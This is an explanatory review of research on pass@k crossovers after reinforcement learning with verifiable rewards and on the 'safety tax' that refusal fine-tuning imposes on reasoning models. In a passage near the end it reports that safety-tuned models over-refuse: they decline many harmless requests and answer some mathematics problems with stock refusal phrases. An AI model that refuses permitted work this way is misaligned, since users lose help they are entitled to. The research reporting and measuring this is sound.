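Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, and a benchmark score is the average over problems. At large $k$, this average approximates coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once.

Since $p$ is unknown, the tester samples $n$ answers per problem, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, counts the $c$ correct ones and calculates

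$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. With 10 answers, 2 of them correct, and $k = 3$, 56 of the 120 groups contain no correct answer, so the estimate is $1 - 56/120$, or about 0.53. This estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into the first formula instead gives 0.49, and this shortcut is too low on average.

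Suppose a benchmark has two problems. The base model solves them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.02, and the trained model with probabilities 0.9 and 0.001.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@7 | pass@256 | pass@4096 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 0.16 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.99 |

The trained model solves more problems with up to six attempts and fewer from the seventh onward. By 4,096 attempts it has nearly caught up, so a gap at $k = 256$ alone can't show that a model has lost an ability.

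### The crossover

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and questions about images. For mathematics, they started from true base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They sampled 128 answers per problem on GSM8K, MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH) and Minerva, and 1,024 per problem on the small competition sets AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. The base and trained models got the same prompt, without worked examples, which probably put the base models at a disadvantage.

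The trained models solved more problems at small $k$, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at $k = 128$. On AIME 2024, the seven-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and none of the others. The pattern was similar for code and images, although the starting models in those tests had already had some post-training.

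Longer training made the loss larger. The table tracks one run of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to each problem and rewards each answer relative to the group's average. Omni-MATH is a set of olympiad problems, and all figures are percentages.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
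| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The Omni-MATH test has 821 problems, so the net loss was about 7 problems after 150 steps and 43 after 450. On MATH-500, coverage rose and then fell. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms at $k = 256$, three finished marginally above the base model on the Omni-MATH test and all six did on MATH-500, although they write that base models consistently overtake trained ones.

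Less varied sampling explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

### How training could lose rare solutions

The ideal solution of the RLVR objective with a KL penalty raises the odds of success on every problem that the base model can solve, so the base model would not overtake it at any number of attempts. Any loss must come from ways in which real training differs from that ideal.

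Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes the loss of coverage to the small number of answers sampled in training. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time and GRPO samples eight answers, 92% of groups contain no correct answer. All eight answers then receive the same reward, so the group gives almost no signal about that problem. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the weights that all problems share, and the rare solution may become rarer before training reinforces it. On this account, the trained model loses coverage on "boundary" problems, which the base model solves less than 10% of the time but has a better than 40% chance of solving in 256 attempts.

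The mechanism is plausible, but Zhou's data are weak support for it. All eight scores for the base model and the first GRPO run exactly match the first two rows of the table above, so they can't count as an independent replication. The paper also reports an average of 654 boundary problems lost but only 201 problems lost overall, which can't both be right because the overall count should include the boundary problems.

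### A theorem about shared strategies

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, gives a mathematical version of the idea that easy problems crowd out hard ones. A model has a fixed list of solution strategies and uses strategy $j$ with probability $w_j$, whatever the problem. Strategy $j$ solves problem $x$ with probability $q_{xj}$, so the model solves it with probability

$$p_x = \sum_j w_j\, q_{xj}$$

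Let $f_j$ be the average success of strategy $j$ over all problems. Training for a time $\tau$ changes the weights to

$$w_j^{\text{new}} = \frac{w_j\, e^{\tau f_j}}{\sum_i w_i\, e^{\tau f_i}}$$

This is the same exponential reweighting as in the ideal solution for a single prompt, except that all problems share one set of weights. Liu shows that the formula is exact for an idealised training method and argues that GRPO stays close to it.

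The first result assumes that each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can. Under this assumption, every update that raises pass@1 makes some problem harder for the model. The proof is that the strategies' weights sum to one, so when one strategy gains weight, another loses it, and the model becomes less likely to solve the problems that only the losing strategy can solve.

The pass@$k$ curves are guaranteed to cross only under the further assumption that the base model's hardest problem can be solved only by strategies whose average success is below the model's pass@1. Training then makes that problem even harder. At large $k$, nearly all remaining failures are on the hardest problems, so the base model's pass@$k$ must eventually exceed the trained model's. Without this assumption, training still lowers the success rate on some problem, but the curves need not cross.

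Suppose a model uses algebra 80% of the time and diagrams 20%. Out of ten problems, algebra can solve nine and diagrams only the tenth, and the right method works half the time. Pass@1 is 37%. With $\tau = 10$, the share of algebra rises to 99.5% and pass@1 to 45%, but success on the tenth problem falls from 10% to 0.2%. In 100 attempts, the chance of solving it at least once drops from nearly 100% to about 20%.

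Liu concludes that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier", but the theorem already assumes this, because the list of strategies never grows and no strategy gets better at any problem. The theorem would not apply if training taught a language model to draw more accurate diagrams or to combine diagrams with algebra. It explains how reweighting existing strategies can be enough to produce a crossover, but not whether real training does only that. The paper's only empirical example uses Zhou's figures.

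### Whether the curves really cross

The evidence for most published crossovers is a plot in which two curves cross. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, points out that this is weak evidence because the estimates at neighbouring values of $k$ reuse the same sampled answers. A few unusual problems can therefore shift a whole stretch of the curve. Error bars drawn separately at each $k$ don't address this.

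Yang's test uses the difference $D(k)$, the trained model's pass@k minus the starting model's on the same problems. Each problem has its own difference curve, and $D(k)$ is their average. To estimate how much this average could vary by chance, the test recalculates it 4,000 times, each time giving every problem one random weight that applies to its entire curve. The results are used to build a band that should contain the whole true curve 95% of the time. A crossover counts as established only if the band lies entirely above zero at some smaller $k$ and entirely below zero at some larger $k$.

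The token limit can determine the result before any statistical analysis. An answer cut off at the limit counts as wrong, and starting models often write longer, less orderly solutions. Yang tested DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and its starting model on the same 1,000 problems at three token limits.

| Token limit | Cut off: starting / trained | Trained model's lead at k = 1 | Lead at the largest k | Crossover |
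| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 | 30.6% / 12.2% | +19.1 points | +0.5 (k = 64) | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% / 1.9% | +8.3 points | −1.1 (k = 256) | Visible, not established |
| 32,000 | 5.6% / 0.4% | +7.6 points | −1.5 (k = 64) | Established |

The tightest limit hid the crossover and more than doubled the trained model's apparent gain at $k = 1$. Limits can also make trained models look worse. On short programming problems with a limit of 2,000 tokens, 50% of the starting model's answers were cut off, compared with 61% to 82% for two trained models, and both trained models trailed at every $k$ up to 64. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, Yang did not establish a loss. In the most extreme case, the base model Qwen2.5 1.5B failed to finish 78% of its answers. Two models trained from it led by 29 and 38 points at $k = 128$, but this is weak evidence of new ability because the base model so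 rarely finished.

### How many crossovers survive

Yang applied the test to nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, at limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens. The curves visibly crossed for six of the models. Only one model, trained from Qwen2.5 7B, met the criterion, and it did so narrowly. None met it after a correction for testing several models.

The other crossovers could still be real. Yang estimates that the test, with 1,000 problems and 256 answers to each, would detect a loss as small as the one measured for the model ProRL only 21% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take 8,000 problems. In addition, half of the problems came from DeepScaleR's training data, and none came from Minerva, where Yue and colleagues found the 9-point gap.

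Yang therefore ran a cleaner test with 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training data, a limit of 32,768 tokens and 128 answers to each problem. "Lost" problems are those that the starting model solved at least once and the trained model never solved, and "gained" problems are the reverse. The numbers of gained problems are derived from the paper's other figures.

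| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Problems lost / gained | Crossover established |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 | 33 / 12 | Yes, between k = 11 and 61 |
| ProRL 1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 | 33 / 11 | Yes, between k = 12 and 63 |
| AceReason 7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 | 14 / 22 | No |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 | 22 / 21 | No |

The smaller models crossed and the larger ones did not, but the four models also had different training recipes, so size may not be the reason. All four started from models that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's reasoning, so the table covers only further reinforcement learning on reasoning models, not the step from a base model to a reasoning model.

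For that step, Yang trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B with four versions of GRPO and one of SFT, then tested the resulting models on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 attempts per problem. All four GRPO models fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts. At 4,096 attempts they trailed by 10 to 17 problems, but the uncertainty bands for those gaps included zero, and only one of the four crossovers met the full criterion. The SFT model, which had learned from worked solutions, stayed ahead of the base model throughout and solved 24 more problems at 4,096 attempts. The training runs lasted only 100 to 132 updates, so longer training could change the results, as it did for Yue and colleagues.

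### The problems that stay unsolved

Reinforcement learning can have opposite effects on problems that were equally difficult before training, so it does not simply make hard problems harder. ProRL's starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

Yang found the same split among the 27 problems that the starting model solved exactly once in 128 attempts. DeepScaleR never solved 59% of them and ProRL never solved 44%, while success on the rest typically rose sevenfold. Some of these failures are due to chance, since a model with a true success rate of 1 in 128 on a problem has a 37% chance of failing all of its next 128 attempts. On average, hard problems became easier with training, and the losses came from 2% to 3% of all problems.

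Luck does not explain some of those losses. In an earlier test at 16,000 tokens, ProRL had failed to solve 22 problems that its starting model could solve. After 4,352 attempts at each, 13 were still unsolved. More than 99% of the trained models' answers to such problems ended normally, so truncation did not cause the failures, and Yang found no correct answer that the grader had missed. The models kept giving the same wrong answer to a problem, and in half the cases it was also the starting model's most common mistake.

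Yang then gave ProRL the beginning of a correct solution to nine of these problems. It never reached the right answer when given the first 128 tokens, and did so 17% of the time when given the first 4,096, which was nearly the whole solution. ProRL once derived the step needed for the correct answer, then expressed doubt about it and returned to its usual mistake. This is among the best evidence that reinforcement learning can cause a real loss, since neither thousands of samples nor a strong hint restored the answers, though a different prompt still might.

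### Lucky guesses and Cover@τ

Pass@k counts any correct final answer, however the model reached it. On a test with 30 possible answers, blind guessing has a 99% chance of hitting the right one within 128 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, yet 1,024 blind guesses per problem would still get 64% of the problems right. A base model with more varied answers gets more problems right by chance, so guessing can make it overtake the trained model as k grows, without any difference in ability.

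Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, give an example from OMEGA, a collection of generated mathematics problems. One set of probability questions has only 30 distinct answers, and with 8,192 attempts the starting model reached a pass@k of 100%. They propose measuring Cover@τ instead, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a proportion $\tau$ of its attempts:

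$$\text{Cover@}\tau = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\{p_i \ge \tau\}$$

where $T$ is the number of problems and $p_i$ is the success rate on problem $i$. In the two-problem example, the base model's Cover@0.01 is 100% and the trained model's is 50%. At a threshold of 0.2 both score 50%, and at 0.8 the base model scores zero while the trained model still scores 50%.

Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

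$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau\; d\tau$$

At $k = 256$, 92% of the weight falls on thresholds below 1%, so pass@256 almost entirely measures whether a model ever solves a problem.

On five OMEGA tasks with problems unlike those in training, the starting model, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, had a Cover@0.2 of 14.9% and a Cover@0.8 of 1.1%. After GRPO, these rose to 22.7% and 12.0%. On the probability questions, the starting model scored much higher than the GRPO-trained model at large $k$, but its coverage fell sharply when the threshold rose to 2.5%, which is below the success rate of random guessing among 30 answers.

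Cover@τ is useful, but it doesn't settle the dispute about coverage. At a threshold of 0.2, it counts a problem as unsolved if the model solves it properly only once in a hundred attempts, and these are the problems that trained models are said to stop solving. Such rare solutions are also valuable whenever a program can identify them. A threshold slightly above the guessing rate is enough to exclude guesses.

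Reading the solutions is a more direct check. Yue and colleagues examined the GSM8K problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, they removed problems that looked guessable, and the crossover remained on the other 18. Among the hardest of these, the base model had a valid solution for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6. They also found crossovers in code, where a guess almost never passes the tests.

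*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) is less favourable to the base model. It introduces CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and reports that Qwen2.5 32B often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. The two findings are compatible, because the attempts at a problem can include one valid solution among many that reached the answer by luck. However, CoT-Pass@K depends on the grader, which here was a language model with eight billion parameters.

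### Training that widens coverage

Rewarding correct answers does not always cause a crossover. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with evolution strategies, which make many copies of a model with small random changes to the weights and move the model towards the copies that earn the most reward. After training on GSM8K, the GRPO models fell below their starting models at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons. Evolution strategies raised the average score at 1, 16 and 32 attempts, though GRPO raised it more at a single attempt. Thirty-two attempts are too few to learn much about rare solutions.

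Scale may matter too. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter base model without human-written solutions. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They call these phases discovery and sharpening, but the first phase may partly have drawn out abilities the base model already had. The base model rarely wrote out its reasoning, and the paper describes the first phase as unlocking dormant pathways.

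The developers of ProRL argue that long training on varied tasks expands what a model can solve. Yang's test doesn't support this for competition mathematics, where ProRL lost three times as many solvable problems as it gained. The test didn't cover the other kinds of task.

The clearest gains come from training on solutions from another source. Yue and colleagues found that a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's reasoning beat its base model at every $k$ they measured, and Yang's SFT model also stayed ahead. The training data could supply methods that these models would almost never have produced on their own, whereas RLVR can only reinforce a model's own attempts.

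### New abilities and more reliable old ones

Many apparent gains from reinforcement learning come from models more reliably solving problems they could already solve some of the time. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, and got right after training. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved all 29 at least once, and 23.5% of its attempts were correct. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for factual questions, with trained models clearly ahead up to 64 attempts and the gap narrowing towards 256.

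Tests of whether a model can combine skills come closer to testing for new abilities. *Select and Improve* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on chains of three to five small algebra problems, in which each answer feeds into the next. The model improved substantially if its earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, but not at all if that fine-tuning had covered only the separate skills. The paper notes that other researchers have taught models to combine skills through reinforcement learning, so the result may depend on the set-up. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models often exceeded 69% accuracy on skills they had practised separately but usually failed on problems that needed both. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

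The dispute is partly about what counts as a "new" ability. Strictly speaking, the base model can already produce almost any solution, even if only with a tiny probability. If a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each step right 10% of the time, it will complete the solution once in ten billion attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model will complete it about 35% of the time. Training can therefore put a solution within practical reach even when the base model could already perform every step.

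A claim of new ability therefore needs a stated number of attempts. If a base model fails all 4,096 attempts at a problem, a tester can be 95% confident that its success rate on that problem is below about 0.07%. The base model must also have had a suitable prompt and enough tokens to finish. The trained model should solve fresh problems of the same kind regularly and by valid reasoning. A claim of lost ability needs the same evidence with the models' roles reversed. In October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) described whether RLVR teaches new abilities as still debated.

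## Safety training applied to reasoning models

Most of the comparisons so far involve released models that differ from their starting models in several ways at once. With safety training, researchers can run something closer to a controlled experiment by fine-tuning one finished reasoning model on examples of refusing harmful requests and testing its reasoning before and after. In the worst case, training on about a thousand such examples cut a model's score on competition mathematics from 81% to 10%. The damage was much smaller when the model had first rewritten the examples in its own words, and it mostly disappeared when training also rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems.

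### The safety tax

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named the effect in *Safety Tax*. They started with s1.1-32B, the version of Qwen2.5 32B Instruct trained on about a thousand worked solutions. It was better at reasoning than the original but less safe. They fine-tuned it for five passes over 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they built, every harmful question is followed by a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. In SafeChain, the responses contain long chains of thought. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

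| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered reasoning accuracy by 31 points and left the model worse than it was before any reasoning training. On MATH-500 alone, the model solved 214 fewer problems, far too many to be due to chance.

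The evidence that training on SafeChain damages reasoning is weaker. After the training, the model solved 21 fewer of the 500 MATH problems, 14 fewer of the 198 GPQA questions and 3 fewer of the 30 AIME problems, but these results have no error bars. SafeChain's developers had also reported that their data improved reasoning on some benchmarks.

Two other reasoning models built on the same instruct model also lost accuracy on GPQA after safety training. With DirectRefusal, DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model lost 15.2 points and LIMO, another model trained on a small set of worked solutions, lost 14.6. With SafeChain, the DeepSeek model lost 1.0 point and LIMO lost 8.1. SafeChain also failed to reduce LIMO's rate of harmful answers, which went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

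In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the training of s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal with the same learning rate and number of passes. GPQA accuracy fell to 35.4%, as before, but MATH-500 accuracy fell to 74.4%, compared with 48.8% in the earlier run. The loss is therefore repeatable, but its size in mathematics depends on details of the training run or the test. One difference is that Xie and colleagues capped outputs at 5,000 tokens.

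### Rewriting the safety data

SafeChain's responses came from a DeepSeek model, which may be why training on them did so little harm to DeepSeek's own distilled model. Huang and colleagues suggested that safety data does less damage when it resembles what the model already writes. Xie and colleagues generalized this into the hypothesis that the safety tax comes from training on text unlike the model's own. This is plausible because the training loss on a token is minus the logarithm of its probability, so text that the model would rarely write has a high loss. It therefore changes the weights more, and the model also uses those weights for mathematics. The hypothesis could also explain why Olmo 3 Think got worse after fine-tuning on a stronger Qwen model's answers.

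To test the idea, Xie and colleagues developed distribution-grounded refinement (DGR), in which the model rewrites the safety data before training on it. They prompt the model to restate the reasoning in each safety example in its own words, then to do the same for the final answer. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the rewriting task, a filter rejects it and they use the original text instead. The fine-tuning method is unchanged.

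They tested the method mainly on s1.1-7B, with DirectRefusal and two other datasets of about a thousand examples each, R1-ACT and STAR-1. R1-ACT uses a fixed three-step structure for judging whether a request is harmful, and STAR-1 uses more deliberate reasoning based on written safety policies. The reasoning score is an average over GPQA, MATH-500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Before safety training, the model scored 57.8% on reasoning and responded safely to 38.3% of harmful requests.

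| Safety data | Reasoning: original data | Reasoning: rewritten data | Share of the loss avoided | Safe responses: original / rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 77% | 99.5 / 96.3 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 58% | 98.4 / 98.4 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 20% | 98.4 / 98.1 |

Training on DirectRefusal lowered the model's MATH-500 score from 81.4% to 10.2%, while training on the rewritten version lowered it to 65.6%. The larger s1.1-32B was tested on AIME instead of MMLU-Pro. Its average score fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original data and to 60.1% with the rewritten data. Rewriting the data prevented much of the loss, but the smaller model's best result was still nine points below its starting score.

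The loss disappeared when they trained only a small set of added weights on the rewritten data. The smaller model scored 59.2% on reasoning and responded safely 98.7% of the time. The matching run on the original data is a poor control because the training seems to have had almost no effect. The model stayed as unsafe as before, and five of its eight benchmark scores did not change at all, including one on a test of 12,032 questions.

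### How much the mismatch explains

Xie and colleagues also varied the amount of mismatch. As they increased the number of original DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. When they fixed the number at 600 and increased the share that was rewritten from none to all, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. In both experiments, models whose outputs stayed closer to the starting model's were more accurate.

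This correlation is less informative than it sounds, because the researchers measured similarity on the models' answers to MATH-500 after training, not between the safety data and the model's own writing. A model that can no longer solve a problem will write something different from a model that can, so low similarity may be a result of the damage. The first experiment also changes the amount of training along with the mismatch. The second experiment is better, though its accuracy at the starting point, 600 examples with none rewritten, is 12.6 points away from the accuracy at the end of the first, which looks like the same condition. Unless the two accuracies come from different benchmarks, that gap shows how much the results vary between runs.

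Rewriting also changes more than how closely the data matches the model. DirectRefusal repeats one short piece of reasoning a thousand times, and rewriting probably makes it longer and more varied. The two datasets with a fixed pattern did the most damage and improved the most when rewritten, while STAR-1 did less damage and improved little. Repetition could therefore explain much of the result. Having a different model rewrite the data, with equal length and variety, would separate the effect of repetition from the effect of matching the model.

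Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, give the mismatch hypothesis a mathematical form. Let $\pi$ be the model's distribution over responses to a harmful request, $P$ the probability that a response is safe, and $\pi^*$ the same distribution with the unsafe responses filtered out. For any distribution $q$ that contains only safe responses,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log P$$

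The last term is the same for every $q$, and the first is zero only when $q$ equals $\pi^*$. Training the model on its own safe responses is therefore the smallest change that makes it safe, and training on a teacher's responses requires a larger change if their distribution differs. For a model that responds safely 38% of the time, the minimum divergence is 0.97. Their method steers the model towards refusals, filters the results with a safety classifier and fine-tunes on what remains. They report large safety gains with competitive reasoning performance on DeepSeek's distilled models and Qwen3. However, the formula measures change only on harmful requests, and a small change there does not guarantee a small change on mathematics problems.

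### Whether the ability is still there

Several details suggest that s1.1-7B can still do some of the mathematics it gets wrong after safety training. After R1-ACT, it scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing among the usual ten options would score about 10%. It must often have given no scorable answer, whether because it refused, ran out of tokens or used the wrong format. Even before safety training it scored only 28.7%, half the score of the instruct model it came from, so the test probably already understated its ability.

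Xie and colleagues found that models trained on DirectRefusal and STAR-1 relied heavily on stock phrases from the safety data, such as "I should not answer this question". They use this finding to explain why the wording of the MATH-500 answers changed so much. If the models wrote such phrases in reply to mathematics problems, part of the safety tax comes from models refusing to answer.

Researchers call a loss spurious forgetting if the score falls but the knowledge remains and can be recovered. Zheng, Cai and colleagues tested this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025). They pretrained a model on 100,000 biographies of invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

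The researchers then briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining data did not contain the answers to the test questions, so the model could answer them only if it had retained the facts. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the model at 150 steps and to 96% for the model at the end of training. This method therefore failed to recover about 4% of the answers for the final model. The rest of the fall in accuracy occurred because the model failed to use information it still had.

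Training on unrelated tasks sometimes restores lost accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model on eight different tasks in sequence, its accuracy on some of the earlier tasks dropped, occasionally to zero, and then rebounded while the model was learning later ones.

Their best-known example, on safety, is less convincing. Ten examples that gave Llama 2 7B Chat a new, fully obedient identity lowered its safety score from 100% to 0%, and ten refusals of harmful requests raised it back to about 99%. But a model can get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples raised s1.1-7B's share of safe responses from 38% to 88–98%, but lowered the share of harmless requests it did not refuse from 100% to 30–52%. Ten examples can teach a model to refuse, so Llama's recovery does not show that its original ability to tell harmful requests from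 harmless ones had survived.

Mathematics would be a better test because ten examples can't teach a model to solve MATH-500. A tester could take a model that lost accuracy in safety training, fine-tune it on ten worked solutions and test it on other problems. If most of the lost accuracy returned, the safety training had suppressed the ability rather than erased it.

### How training can hide knowledge

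Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how knowledge can disappear from a model's answers and then return. They used two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and fine-tuned the model on new facts whose answers overlapped with those in B but not A. The model's recall of A collapsed, partly recovered even though A never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.

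They reproduced this in a small network. Each fact has an input vector, part of which is common to all facts, and $\alpha$ measures the strength of the common part. Early in fine-tuning, the internal representation $h$ of every old fact moves at a rate of approximately

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -\alpha\, \bar{\delta}$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is the average gradient of the loss over the new facts. All the old facts move in the same direction, so they keep their positions relative to one another, but the network's output shifts towards the kind of answer found in the new data. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, this shift starts to cause errors on them too, and further training reverses it. That reversal depends on a normalisation layer, which keeps the overall size of the representation fixed. Smaller changes specific to each fact continue to build up, and these cause the lasting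 loss.

When the answers to the new facts were spread across the whole range, forgetting was gradual, with no sudden collapse. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored the old facts.

These experiments tested recall of facts, so applying their results to reasoning is speculative. A thousand nearly identical refusals are an extreme case of new data with only one kind of answer. If the same mechanism affects reasoning, DirectRefusal should cause a large but mostly reversible loss of reasoning ability, and more varied safety data should cause a smaller loss.

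### Safety training that keeps mathematics scores level

In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two of DeepSeek's distilled models with reinforcement learning and found no general loss in mathematics. Their method, RECAP, begins some of the model's responses with flawed reasoning and rewards the model for recovering. The flawed reasoning is unsafe for harmful requests and overcautious for harmless ones. The training set had 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems.

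Each cell in the table gives MATH-500, GSM8K and AIME 2024 scores, averaged over three runs. For AIME, the model has 16 attempts at each problem.

| Training | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Qwen, 14 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.0 / 90.3 / 70.0 | 86.4 / 95.2 / 86.7 |
| Supervised, STAR-1 safety data only | 81.8 / 90.7 / 66.7 | 87.2 / 95.9 / 86.7 |
| Supervised, mixed data | 81.9 / 91.3 / 63.3 | 89.6 / 95.9 / 83.3 |
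| Ordinary reinforcement learning, mixed data | 82.2 / 93.7 / 66.7 | 88.8 / 97.2 / 86.7 |
| RECAP, mixed data | 83.6 / 93.7 / 70.0 | 90.0 / 97.8 / 86.7 |

RECAP raised the share of safe responses on one test from 58% to almost 100% for the Llama model and from 69% to 99% for the Qwen model. On a sample of 250 safety responses, the standard deviation across three runs was between 0.5 and 1.0 points. If the mathematics scores vary by a similar amount, a loss as large as the one Huang and colleagues found would be easy to distinguish from that variation. On AIME, each problem is worth 3.3 points.

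Reinforcement learning does not fully explain why the scores held steady. Three-fifths of the training prompts were mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH, so the training could have repaired damage as it occurred. Supervised training also kept MATH-500 and GSM8K scores level, both on the same mixture and on STAR-1 alone, although STAR-1 had cut the MATH-500 score of s1.1-7B from 81.4% to 54.3%. DeepSeek trained its distilled models on far more reasoning data than the thousand examples used for s1.1, which may make their reasoning harder to disrupt.

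Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, also mixed safety and reasoning data, and added a rule for conflicts between them. At each step, the training computes one gradient for safety, $g_s$, and another for reasoning, $g_r$. If they point in opposing directions, so that their inner product is negative, it replaces the safety gradient with

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\langle g_s, g_r \rangle}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

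The correction removes the part of the safety gradient $g_s$ that opposes the reasoning gradient $g_r$ and would harm reasoning. If $g_r$ is (1, 0) and $g_s$ is (−1, 2), for example, the corrected safety gradient is (0, 2). The correction is guaranteed to prevent this harm only for small steps and for the kinds of reasoning in the training data.

The average score of DeepSeek's distilled models on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge went from 45.9% to 47.4% at 1.5 billion parameters, from 65.5% to 64.8% at 7 billion, and from 73.4% to 73.8% at 14 billion. These averages are given without standard deviations. The 7-billion-parameter model's average changed little, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. Those percentages are consistent with a set of 166 problems, so the fall is about ten problems.

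Among the comparison methods in the same study, reinforcement learning with a single reward for safe responses lowered the three averages by 0.9 to 3.8 points, and supervised training on STAR-1 lowered them by 2.5 to 4.7 points. The mismatch hypothesis would predict this modest advantage for reinforcement learning, because it trains a model on its own outputs.

### From small open models to laboratory pipelines

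The largest losses all come from academic experiments on small open models. Huang and colleagues call their procedure a simplified model of how companies produce reasoning models. One important simplification is that they trained on safety data alone after the reasoning training had finished, with no data to preserve mathematical ability. Xie and colleagues did the same. By contrast, DeepSeek's report on R1 describes a final stage of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness that also continues to refine the model's reasoning. Developers can also test each checkpoint and change the training if a score falls.

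Because the researchers control the data and have the model from before and after training, these experiments can show that safety training can damage reasoning and identify which parts of the training make the damage worse. They cannot show how much reasoning ability a commercial model has lost, since that would require the laboratory's own scores from before and after its safety training.

Sun and colleagues came closest to that scale when they applied their method to the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. The loss is small, but MMLU tests knowledge more than long reasoning, and the method was designed to prevent safety training from damaging reasoning.

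### A change of style without a loss of accuracy

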